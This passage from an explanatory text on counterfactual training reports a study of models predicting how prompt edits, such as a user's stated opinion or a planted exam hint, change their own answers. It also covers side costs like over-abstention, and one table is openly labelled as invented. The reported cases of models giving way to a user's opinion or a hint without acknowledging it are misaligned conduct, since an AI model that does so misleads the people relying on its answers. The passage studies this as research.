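Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that training can also carry over well. They trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. An investigating model looked for odd responses in real conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

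In each training example, a model is shown its own response and asked whether a particular edit would have changed it. The right answer is "yes" if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the models on prompts with a planted hint, which the training did not target, and asked whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The table shows how often each model said "yes".

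| Model and test | Hint had changed the answer, before → after training | Hint had not changed it, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, both models gave nearly the same answer every time. Afterwards, both could distinguish the cases to some extent, even though the task was somewhat different from the training data. The gain was uneven, and the larger model still missed most of the opinions that had changed its answer. The models probably didn't learn to inspect themselves, because another model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

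A model that can predict or admit an influence can still give in to it. The hint test can't measure resistance, because it only includes items where the model's answer already agreed with the hint. In a variant of the training, Karvonen and colleagues penalized any change in Qwen3-8B's ordinary output. The model still learned to predict influences, and its behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same, though its predictions were no better than those of the version trained without the penalty. A builder who wants a model to both predict and resist influences has to train and score the two skills separately.

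### Costs to measure alongside the gains

Training against a shortcut can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer in familiar data. Training on Howard and colleagues' edits lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews by about half a point. But *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), which trained models to match images with captions, reports a gain on its own ordinary test, though it notes such losses in earlier work. A small loss may be worth accepting if the model will be used on inputs where the shortcut fails.

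Training on deleted evidence can also teach a model to abstain too readily. If every altered document is labelled "not enough information", the model can learn to abstain whenever it sees signs of editing. Atanasova and colleagues trained on three versions of each item: the original evidence, the original with an irrelevant sentence added, and the evidence with something necessary removed. The first two keep the original label, so an edit alone doesn't predict the "not enough information" label.

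Training on misleading insertions carries a further risk, that the model will ignore inserted sentences that are true and relevant. The test is to delete the opening year from the Harlow document and add "The answer is 1931, as the plaque on the east tower confirms" to the document itself. That sentence is now the only evidence, and the model should use it. Suppose the model from the start of this section gave these invented results:

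| Measure | Before training | After ordinary examples | After pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on unedited documents | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Abstentions when the evidence is present | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Right answers when the inserted sentence is the only evidence | 87% | 88% | 34% |

The first two drawbacks are modest and might be acceptable, but the third is not. It also shows that the model has not learned to check sentences against their source, since a model that had would have used this source.
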